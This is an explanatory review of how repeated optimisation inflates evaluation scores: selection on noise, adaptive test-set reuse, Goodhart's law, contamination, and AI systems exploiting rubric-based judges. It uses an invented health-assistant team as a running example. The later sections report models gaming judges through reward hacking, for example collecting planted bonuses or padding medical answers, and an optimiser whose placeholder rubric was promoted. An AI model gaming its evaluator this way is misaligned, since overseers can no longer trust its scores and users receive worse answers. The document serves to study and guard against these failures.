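# Overfitting of evaluation metrics through repeated optimisation, and procedural safeguards against it

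## How repeated optimisation spoils a measurement

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns a system's outputs into a score. Developers of AI systems use these scores in a loop. They change a prompt, a model or a piece of control code, score the result, keep the higher-scoring version and repeat. When this loop runs long enough on the same metric, the metric overfits, meaning that the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure rises more slowly, stops rising or falls. Statisticians and economists have known versions of this problem for decades, but it matters more now that programs can run the whole loop unsupervised.

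Many published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a metric for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, adds a third element to this definition, the phenomenon that the task and metric together represent. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon.

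Take an invented team that runs an assistant for health questions. The answers are free text, so the team cannot simply match them against a key. It writes a rubric, a list of 12 weighted criteria such as "names the symptoms that call for urgent care", and gives it to a judge, a second language model that marks each criterion as met or unmet. An answer's score is then

score = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. The team also follows slices, which are defined subsets of the questions with scores of their own: questions about children, say, or about drug interactions. To find out how far to trust the judge, it has had physicians grade 1,200 answers.

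The team wants to know whether physicians would approve of the answers that future patients will get. It can easily measure, as often as it likes, how one judge scores answers to the questions on file using one rubric. Those questions are only a sample of what future patients will ask, and the judge's verdict stands in for a physician's. Repeated optimisation can therefore raise the score by fitting the answers to those particular questions or to the judge's preferences, without making physicians more likely to approve of the answers future patients get.

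### What people tune against a score

The system under test is the most obvious thing to tune. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) compared their own company's optimiser with GEPA, a program that rewrites an agent's prompt based on its past runs. The model's weights stayed fixed, and only the harness changed, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. On the 12 computer tasks that GEPA used for tuning, the agent's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. On a set of 22 tasks, made up of those 12 and 10 new ones, the tuned agent passed 54.5% and the untuned agent 56.8%. With two trials per task, the tuned agent passed two more trials on the first set and one fewer on the second, and chance could easily produce both differences. The prompt is better evidence of overfitting, because it grew from 5 lines to 103 and the new text consisted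 of lessons for individual tasks.

Repeated optimisation can also change the evaluator, through the wording of the rubric or the judge's prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report from an engineer who ran such loops in production, describes a judge of code quality whose prompt was tuned on 15 code directories. It reached 80% exact agreement with senior engineers on those 15, but exact agreement fell to 51.9% on the full set of 54. A model had supplied the labels for the other 39 directories, so part of the fall may come from the labels. In an earlier prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the scoring code filled in a 3 out of 5 everywhere without a warning. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings had been, the measured error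 fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the prompt with the placeholder.

The last step is the analysis, where our team could drop questions it considers badly worded, rerun answers that failed to parse, or lead its report with the slice that improved most. Each choice may be defensible. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) extends the critique of "researcher degrees of freedom" from research on human subjects to AI experiments. The critique is that analysts with many reasonable options can end up at the pattern they hoped for without meaning to fish for it. The options also multiply, so three choices each for model, prompt, decoding settings, retries, parsing and metric make 729 possible experiments.

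### Selection on noise

Suppose for the moment that the judge is always right and that each answer is simply correct or incorrect. The team writes twenty versions of the assistant, and every one of them would answer 70% of all health questions correctly. It scores each version on 200 questions. The standard error of one score, the typical distance between it and the true 70%, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032,

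or about 3.2 percentage points. Some versions happen to draw questions that suit them and land at 73% or 74%; others land at 66%. The team looks at the highest.

The expected best score follows from a standard result on the largest of several random draws. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) tabulate the constants in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. For twenty independent, normally distributed errors of equal spread, the largest averages 1.87 standard errors above zero. The best of the twenty should therefore show about 70 + 1.87 × 3.2, or 76%, even though nothing has improved. The same calculation applies to twenty wordings of the judge's prompt that each agree with the physicians 70% of the time, if the team scores them on 200 of the graded answers.

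| Versions tried, all truly 70% correct | Expected best score on 200 cases | Expected best score on 800 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.8% | 70.9% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 71.9% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| 20 | 76.1% | 73.0% |
| 50 | 77.3% | 73.6% |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so quadrupling the number of cases halves it.

The calculation overstates the usual case because it treats the versions' errors as independent. A team normally scores all versions on the same questions, and the versions tend to fail on the same ones. If any two versions' scores correlate at 0.5, the expected best score drops from 76% to about 74%. Viakhirev and colleagues tested the effect of sharing questions with eight configurations of one small language model and a budget of 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. When all eight shared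 the 64 questions, the winner's reported score exceeded the best configuration's true score by 3.1 points on average. When each got 8 questions of its own, the excess was 18.9 points, partly because a score on 8 questions is so imprecise. With shared questions, the winning configuration was on average only 0.4 points worse than the truly best one, so selection usually found a good configuration even though it inflated the reported score.

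The calculation assumes that the team wrote all twenty versions before seeing any score. If earlier scores guide later versions, which is called adaptive overfitting, the inflation can be larger than calculated.

Public leaderboards show the plain effect. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used a snapshot of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which ranked 173 models on 500 software-engineering tasks. They drew random subsets of the tasks, ranked the models again on each, and measured how far each winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on all 500. They then scaled that excess to the full sample size. By this estimate, luck added 0.9 points to the 79.2% score shared by the two leading models. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping a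 benchmark private does not help, because the bias comes from the size of the sample and arises even if no tasks leak. Most benchmark papers don't give readers the means to see this bias, as Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of those they reviewed.

### Evaluator exploitation

The judge can also be wrong. One of the team's criteria reads "names the warning signs and explains why they matter", but the judge tends to mark it as met when an answer only names the signs. A version that adds a bare list of warning signs to every reply will therefore gain points on many questions without explaining anything. This is called evaluator exploitation, a rise in score that comes from errors or gaps in the judge or the rubric rather than from better work.

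Adding more cases does not fix this. A version's average score is the sum of its true quality, the judge's systematic error on that version, and sampling error. As the number of cases grows, the sampling error averages out towards zero, but the systematic error stays the same. If the list of warning signs adds 6 undeserved points on 200 questions, it adds about 6 on 20,000.

Wahi reports a clear case in which an optimiser rewrote the prompt of an agent that checked contracts, and a judge compared the agent's explanations with reference ones. The optimiser settled on a stiff formula, full of words the judge favoured, to open every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

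*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of this problem. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, as with the warning signs, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric itself omits something important. If none of our 12 criteria penalises false statements, for example, an answer can score higher by covering more ground even if it gets some of it wrong. A better judge fixes only the first problem. Mahmoud and colleagues found many judge errors on 300 medical and 300 science prompts kept out of training, so a system that has learned to exploit a judge also does so on new questions.

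### Goodhart's law

Both mechanisms are examples of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in the context of monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

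The regressional variant of Goodhart's law is the simplest. If the metric M equals the goal G plus random noise, then selecting for high M also selects for high noise, and G will predictably be lower than M. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this affects every inexact metric. Selection on noise is the case in which the noise comes from the luck of the sample. The variant also covers judge errors that happen to favour one version over another, and adding more questions does not remove those errors.

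The other three variants bear on evaluator exploitation:

- In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into territory where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. The rubric may track physicians' opinions well on ordinary answers and badly on answers five times as long.
- In the causal variant, someone acts on a feature that merely accompanied quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example: if informative answers tend to be long, a learned scorer may reward length, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.
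- In the adversarial variant, another party with goals of its own works on the metric, as a supplier might who tunes a product to a rubric that the buyer has published.

The distribution of the errors determines whether optimisation only inflates the measurement or also harms the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, M equal to G plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, pushing M higher brings ever smaller gains in G but does no harm. If very large errors are common enough, with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, higher M goes with lower G among the top scores. This would happen to the health team if a phrase got the judge to mark all 12 criteria as met. Versions that use the phrase would then fill the top of the team's ranking.

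### Contamination

A model can also score too well because of contamination, which usually means that test items or their answers were in the training data. Like overfitting, contamination produces a high score on the benchmark and weaker results elsewhere, but it does not require repeated scoring and can inflate even the first score anyone computes. Bean and colleagues use the term more broadly, writing that years of choosing methods by their results on one benchmark end up "effectively contaminating" it. Distinguishing contamination from overfitting is more useful in practice because the remedies differ.

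Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, extend the term differently, to any answer-related information that reaches the system by a route other than the ability under test. In their account, a private test set closes only the direct route, where the items themselves leak. If the health team had written its questions from published case reports, the model might know the reports without having seen the questions. A question's answer may also have become public after the question was written, the question may follow a pattern that is very common in the training data, or an agent may look the answer up during the test. Angulo and colleagues distinguish contamination from gaming a grader by whether the interference affected the system's knowledge of the answer or the scorer's treatment of a finished answer.

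### What fresh data can reveal

The standard precaution is to divide the data into three sets by use. Anyone may read the texts and errors in the fitting set, which machine-learning papers usually call the training set, to write or propose changes. The team compares candidates on the development set as often as it needs. It leaves the confirmation set unused until one final check, which it specifies beforehand.

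*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between which candidate looked best on the cases used in a search and how well that candidate can be expected to do on new cases. The development score can be used for both purposes if there has been no search. After a search, it only identifies the candidate that looked best, so some cases must be held back to estimate how well that candidate will do on new ones.

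Suppose the team's best version scores 76% on the development set. If the lead was luck, its score on 200 fresh questions will fall to around 70%, give or take 3 points. Fresh questions will also lower the score of a slice that looked good by chance, and they will expose direct contamination if they have never been public. But if the 6 points came from the list of warning signs, the version will score 76% again on fresh questions graded by the same judge. To detect this, the team needs a different evaluator, either physicians or a reference judge (a stronger or independent model that had no part in the optimisation). If that evaluator uses the same 12 criteria, it can catch the first judge's mistakes but will still miss whatever the rubric leaves out. Some of the grading must therefore assess the answer as a whole, without the rubric.

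## How much a reused test set inflates scores

The health team wrote all twenty of its equally good versions before it saw a score, yet the best one still gained about 6 points by luck. When each result can shape the next version, the possible inflation grows much faster with the number of versions. Researchers who looked for such inflation in popular benchmarks and competitions up to 2019 found little, but later studies of automated search and of small test sets have found more.

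### Two rates of growth

Suppose a team scores k versions on the same n cases, and the answer key is correct. If the team fixed all k versions in advance, the largest error grows roughly as √(log k / n). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper about leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, get this rate from a standard inequality. The probability that at least one of the k scores misses the version's true accuracy by more than ε is at most

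2k · exp(−2nε²).

Setting this probability to 5% and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n). With 4,000 cases and 400 versions, ε is 3.5 percentage points, so the team can be 95% confident that all 400 scores lie within 3.5 points of their true values. With 40,000 versions, ε rises only to 4.2 points, because it depends on the number of versions only through the logarithm.

If each version may depend on earlier scores, the guarantee has to cover every version the team might have written. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) count these versions in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. A score on n cases can take n + 1 values, and each value might lead the team to write a different next version. Over k rounds, the number of possible versions can therefore reach about (n + 1)^(k−1). The logarithm of that number, roughly k log n, replaces log k in the first rate. If we ignore the factor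 log n, which grows slowly, the error can now reach about √(k / n). For 400 versions and 4,000 cases, √(log k / n) is about 0.04 and √(k / n) is about 0.32.

### Scoring 60% by guessing

Blum and Hardt also show that a competitor can reach the second rate without knowing anything about the subject. Imagine a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions with a secret key. Anyone may submit answers as often as they like, and learns only the percentage that is correct. A guesser could then proceed as follows:

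1. Fill in 400 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every answer.
2. Submit each sheet and note its score.
3. Reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which turns a score of 49.4% into 50.6%.
4. For each question, give the answer that most of the 400 sheets now give.

The standard error of one sheet's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 4,000), or 0.79 points. A normally distributed score lies on average 0.80 standard errors from its mean, so after the reversals the sheets score about 50.63% on average. On any one question, an average of about 202.5 of the 400 sheets are right, with a standard deviation of 10. This average is a quarter of a standard deviation above 200, so the majority is right on about 60% of the questions. If the sheets had also covered questions outside the test, the majority would be right on only 50% of those.

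When k is well below n, the vote scores about 1/2 + (1/π)√(k / n). The sheets' small advantages add up in proportion to k, while the random scatter in the number of correct votes grows only as √k. The vote's score therefore keeps rising long after the best single sheet's score has almost stopped rising.

| Random answer sheets | Best single sheet, before reversals | Majority vote, same 4,000 questions | Majority vote, new questions |
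|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 51.7% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt's own procedure discards the sheets that score below 50% instead of reversing them. It is weaker, reaching about 57% with 400 sheets, but its advantage grows at the same rate. They tried it on a simulated competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. The final vote scored well above 50% on the leaderboard but stayed close to 50% on the other 8,000 labels.

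Only the last step uses the scores, since the coin tosses are made without them. A well-meaning developer can take the same step by combining the models that did best on a test set. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, point out that the vote resembles boosting and other common ways of combining models. Suppose the health team makes this mistake with its judge. It tries fifty judge prompts whose pass-or-fail verdicts are no better than coin tosses, reverses the verdicts of those that disagree with the physicians more often than not, and lets all fifty vote. If the team used 200 graded answers, the vote would agree with the physicians on about 66% of them, but on only 50% of new answers. If it used all 1,200 graded answers, agreement on those answers would fall to about 56%.

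### Why older benchmarks held up

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, lets researchers measure overfitting directly because it splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants submit answers for both parts but see only the public score until the competition ends, when the private score decides the ranking. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

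The competitions showed little overfitting. In the four largest scored by accuracy, which drew between 5,859 and 35,247 submissions, public and private accuracy rose together. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the two differed by only about one percentage point. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within 2 percentage points, and these averages were spread evenly around zero.

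A more sensitive test found slight signs of adaptive overfitting. In most of the four largest competitions, more submissions had improbably large gaps between their two scores than a random split would produce. These gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as adaptive overfitting would produce. But the test sets ranged from about 160,000 to nearly 1.8 million cases, which makes even tiny gaps statistically detectable, and these gaps were too small to change which submissions ranked near the top.

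Five competitions had larger differences. In one, the public and private parts were not random samples of the same data. The other four had small test sets, including one with only 90 public cases and one with about 4,000 recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treated all five as outliers, partly because the gap narrowed among the very best submissions. They suggested 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. A 200-question test set is more like those of the outliers than those of the competitions behind the main result.

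The second large check used two image benchmarks: ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which is smaller and has ten. Researchers had tuned models against both for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

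The pattern across models suggests that something other than overfitting caused drops of that size. If years of tuning had only fitted models to the old images, newer models would have improved on the old test set but not on the new one. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set came with a gain on the new one of 1.1 points for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the model with the highest original score fell less, from 82.9% to 72.2%.

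Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Several paid workers had checked whether each photograph showed the intended category. On a test set built from the photographs that the largest share of workers had accepted, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set. With two other selection rules applied to the same pool, it was 3 and 12 points lower. Small choices in data collection thus changed the scores far more than any overfitting the study could detect. The experiment can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because such a shift would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged.

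Mania and colleagues proposed that similarity between models explains these mild results. Across pairs of 66 ImageNet models, the two models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of the images, compared with 62% expected for models with the same accuracies but independent errors. This overlap limits inflation, as it did among the health team's correlated versions. With 50,000 images and typical accuracy, the ordinary calculation gives 95% confidence that about 257,000 models fixed in advance will all score within one point of their true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity multiplies that number by four.

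The coin-toss sheets, by contrast, match one another on only half of the questions, which is why so many of them provide new information about the answer key. Versions produced by automated search can still be very similar. When Mania and colleagues ran an automatic search for network designs on CIFAR-10, the models it tried matched on 97.5% of the images. However, their stronger guarantee for versions that depend on earlier scores requires high similarity, and they left open whether models for other tasks are as similar as image classifiers. Versions of an assistant that differ by one sentence in the prompt are probably that similar. A search that also rewrites tools and control code may produce versions that fail on very different questions.

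A reused test set is also harder to overfit when each question has more possible answers. On a yes-or-no test, a low score is as useful to the guesser as a high one, because reversing a wrong answer makes it right. With 1,000 possible answers, a wrong guess leaves 999 others. Feldman and colleagues proved that, for a guesser with no prior knowledge, the number of scores needed to reach a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much overfitting is possible for any number of answers.

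Feldman and colleagues also tried to overfit ImageNet on purpose. Their best attack started from a good existing model and, for each image, voted only among the few categories that the model rated most likely. After receiving 5,000 test scores, it had gained about 3 points. On a yes-or-no test of the same size, voting based on coin tosses would gain about 10 points. The health team lacks the protection of many categories when its judge returns only pass or fail.

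As a third explanation, Blum and Hardt suggest that an analyst who only checks whether a new version scores well above the previous best learns little from the other scores. Some leaderboard algorithms enforce this habit by withholding those other scores.

Language models are harder to test in this way, because contamination produces the same drop in scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) uses GSM1k, a fresh set of school arithmetic problems designed as a counterpart to GSM8K. If a model does worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, the cause may be reuse of GSM8K, contamination, or harder new problems, as with the new ImageNet photographs.

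### What automated search has added

Much of the later evidence comes from hyperparameter optimisation, in which a program searches for the best values of settings that a learning algorithm does not learn by itself, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) compared two methods that correspond to the two rates of growth: random search, which chooses settings without regard to earlier scores, and Bayesian optimisation, which uses all the scores so far to decide what to try next. They ran each method 100 times, with 250 trials per run, on 64 data sets. For the larger data sets, the development set held 500 cases.

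After 250 trials of Bayesian optimisation, the winning trial's development score exceeded its score on unseen test data by 3.3 points on average across 29 data sets with two classes. Across 19 data sets with more classes, the average excess was 2.9 points. The median was 2.3 points in both groups, so a minority of data sets with large inflation pulled the averages up.

These figures combine the luck involved in picking the highest scorer with any adaptive overfitting. To separate the two, Schröder and colleagues also measured the inflation of each configuration when the search first proposed it, whether or not it went on to win. Random search should show no trend in this measure, since its proposals don't depend on earlier scores. With Bayesian optimisation, inflation rose with the number of trials on 25 of the 29 two-class data sets and 16 of the 19 with more classes, but on only 3 of the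 16 where the task was to predict a number. On Adult, a two-class data set, the last proposals scored about 0.8 points too high on average, while the eventual winner scored 2.2 points too high. Picking the winner therefore seems to have contributed more to the inflation than adaptivity did.

Adding development cases reduced the inflation from random search much more than the inflation from Bayesian optimisation. With 100 cases from the Adult dataset, the winning score from Bayesian optimisation was inflated 1.1 times as much as the winning score from random search. With 5,000 cases, it was inflated 3.3 times as much. Bayesian optimisation still found better configurations, so its greater inflation was not a reason to prefer random search.

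An inflated score does not harm the choice of version if the search still picks a good one. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) therefore measures harm more directly. At any point in a search, the incumbent is the version with the best development score so far. Overtuning is how much worse the current incumbent truly is than the best earlier incumbent. If it is above zero, the search had already found a better version and then replaced it with one that only looked better. Relative overtuning divides this loss by the largest true improvement that any incumbent had made over the starting point. A value of 0.1 means that the search lost a tenth of that improvement, and a value above 1 means that it ended up worse than it began.

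Schneider and colleagues computed this measure from the records of seven earlier collections of experiments, leaving out searches that never made a noticeable true improvement. About 60% of the remaining searches had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their progress. In about 10%, the final version was worse than the starting one. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in others more than 15% of searches had severe overtuning. These searches all tried settings at random or from a fixed grid, so selection on noise was enough to cause overtuning without any adaptive step. Overtuning was mainly a concern with small data sets.

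Both studies tuned conventional learning algorithms. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had language models optimise an agent's harness. Each model could edit the harness, see detailed results on one set of cases and a single overall score on a second, and submit one final version for a hidden test. The second set, used to choose between versions, held 36 to 98 cases, depending on the task. In 115 of the 162 runs that used this set, the submitted version's score on the hidden test was lower than the best score seen on the second set during the search.

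If the best visible score were an unbiased forecast, about 81 of the 162 runs should have fallen short of it. Ursekar and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the cause is overfitting or a mismatch between the two sets of cases, and they claim only that the best visible score is too optimistic. The count also leaves out how large the shortfalls were. Still, selection on noise probably contributed, because with only 36 cases, a single pass gives a standard error of 8 percentage points for a version that passes half the time. The optimisers did not need many attempts, requesting a median of only eight evaluations per run across the two sets.

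*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) describes a single competition entry, a program that measures muscles in ultrasound images. The competition scored it on 103 public and 206 private images, with lower scores for smaller errors. Kooklan changed the program by hand and afterwards compared how 65 of the individual changes affected the public and private scores.

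Of the 29 changes that moved the public score by 0.01 or more, 23 moved the private score in the same direction. The last 20 changes were small corrections, such as lengthening all the measurements from one type of scanner by 3%. Only 9 of these moved both scores in the same direction, about as many as would be expected by chance. Together, the corrections that Kooklan kept in the final entry improved the public score by 0.00921 but worsened the private score by 0.00025. Kooklan estimated that a correction had to change the public score by 0.011 to 0.017 to be distinguishable from noise, but most were kept for improvements of 0.002 to 0.004.

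To guard against overfitting, Kooklan had also prepared a simpler entry with one length correction for all scanners. It did worse on the private images than the entry with separate corrections. Having fewer settings to tune gave no protection because the single correction still came from the same 103 images, which could not show which value was better. The value that looked best on those images made the private score worse.

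The entry's total score also worsened, from 0.239 on the public images to 0.276 on the private ones, but this is weaker evidence of overfitting. Another participant's published program worsened by a similar amount, from 0.307 to 0.340, when Kooklan ran it unchanged. The private images may have been harder, or that program's author may also have tuned it on the public ones. Comparing scores before and after a single change avoids most of this problem, because harder images affect both versions.

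### What moves a project towards the worst case

The number of cases explains much of the contrast between the older results and the later ones. The first formula allows an error of 1.1 points for 5,000 versions fixed in advance and 50,000 images, compared with 12.9 points for twenty versions and 200 questions. The effective number of cases is smaller when cases are related, as in the Kaggle competition with about 4,000 recordings from seven people. If the health team had written its 200 questions as variations on 40 patient histories, it could not count on the precision of 200 independent questions.

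Automation raises the number of trials and can make each one depend on all earlier scores. When k reaches n, √(k / n) is 1, and the theory no longer rules out any score. With 200 questions, a person who tests one version a day would need most of a year to reach that point, while a program may need only a night. Testing similar versions and using the scores cautiously can keep actual inflation far below this limit. But a program that follows every small difference in score is not using the scores cautiously, and one that combines its best versions in a vote comes close to the guesser's procedure.

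Detailed feedback can inflate a score after only a few trials. A total score on 200 pass-or-fail questions has only 201 possible values, so it carries less than 8 bits of information, while the separate verdicts carry up to 200 bits. On the yes-or-no test, a guesser who saw which answers were wrong could get everything right on the second submission. Kaggle's participants saw only one public number per submission. The health team's judge produces 2,400 verdicts each time it applies the 12 criteria to 200 questions, and an optimiser that reads them alongside the questions can write instructions for individual cases, as GEPA did in its 103-line prompt. The team needs this detail to find out what its assistant gets wrong, but it should get it from questions that don't count towards the reported score.

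## How systems learn to exploit rubrics and judges

The Kaggle and ImageNet studies measured score inflation on tests with an answer key. When a judge applies a rubric instead, evaluator exploitation can also inflate the score. Researchers have measured this most closely in rubric-based reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to raise its rubric score. The health team only rewrites prompts, a much weaker form of optimisation, but its assistant earns points in the same way.

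### From a rubric to a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For a mathematics problem, a program can compute the score, or reward, by checking the final answer. For a health question, a rubric and a judge have to do the program's job. Most of the experiments below used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, in which one training step goes like this:

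1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. The judge marks each criterion in the rubric as met or unmet for each answer.
3. The weighted sum of these verdicts gives answer i a reward Rᵢ between 0 and 1, as in the health team's formula.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. The answer's advantage is Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
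5. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers that each meet six of 12 equally weighted criteria, and the judge wrongly credits one answer with a seventh. The rewards are 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.58, which gives advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. This training step makes answers like the overrated one more likely, although it was no better than the others. Dividing by the standard deviation gives an error worth a twelfth of the points the same effect here as a real difference worth half of them.

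A judge's random errors tend to cancel out over many training steps, but if the judge consistently overrates one kind of answer, the model produces more and more of it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, the model went through 12,519 questions five times and wrote 16 answers to each question every time, so the judge graded about a million answers.

### When the judge credits too much

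Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in four separate runs, one for each combination of judge (weak or strong) and subject (medicine or science). To see whether the rising rewards were deserved, they had three reference judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no influence on training, regrade the answers. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

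They then measured what they call the exploitation rate. It compares the model at two points 25 training steps apart and considers only newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marked as unmet at the earlier point and as met at the later one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel judges reject:

exploitation rate = Σ wₖNₖJₖ / Σ wₖNₖ.

The sums run over all criteria of all test questions. Nₖ is 1 if criterion k is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and Jₖ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise. If the judge newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

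Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate overstates how much the model has learned to exploit the judge. Even if the model did not change, a judge with random errors would reverse some verdicts between the two points, and because the rate counts only new credits, it includes the reversals that favour the answer and leaves out the rest. The rate can also rise because genuine improvements are running out. But random reversals would not raise the average reward, so they do not explain why the weak judge's rewards kept rising after the panel's had levelled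 off.

Scores on HealthBench, a public benchmark of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, diverged in the same way. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

Three kinds of judge error accounted for almost all of the undeserved credit:

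- **Partial credit for compound criteria (36% of cases).** The judge accepts only part of what the criterion asks for, as with the health team's warning signs.
- **Reading in what the answer leaves unsaid (35%).** A criterion might require the answer to tell the patient to stop taking a drug, and the judge infers this from a remark that the drug can be harmful.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The criterion might ask for a particular dose limit, and the judge accepts a general remark about dosage.

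The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The errors occurred even though the prompt told every judge to mark a criterion with several parts as met only if the answer met every part.

Nobody knows in advance which of an ordinary judge's errors a model will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known errors by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. They tested each feature on an instruction-following task and on health conversations, and separately tracked the reward without the bonus.

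In six of the eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus, and the reward excluding the bonus levelled off or fell. The model did not learn to collect it for blessings in the instruction-following task or for the fixed format in health conversations. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model produced these two features too rarely to discover the bonus in the time available. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) likewise predicted which of a judge's errors a model would exploit first. They multiplied how often the model already produced a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepted it.

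Exploitation began as early as step 68 in one setting and as late as step 478 in another, so a check early in training can easily miss it. The damage also varied. Training on health conversations raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without any bonus, but only to 43.2 with the bonus for blessings, and the score fell to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

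Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three judges compare the untrained model with the one trained on medical questions under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of the questions when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

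The answers had nearly tripled in length. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Adding material was therefore probably the easiest way to gain points, although this comparison alone cannot prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured a similar reversal with two sets of criteria. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. Its coverage score uses HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, which resemble those used in training. Its appropriateness score uses physician-consensus criteria that the study held out from training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in other text.

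Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same judge, not used in training, graded both, so a difference between judges can't explain the gap. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that case.

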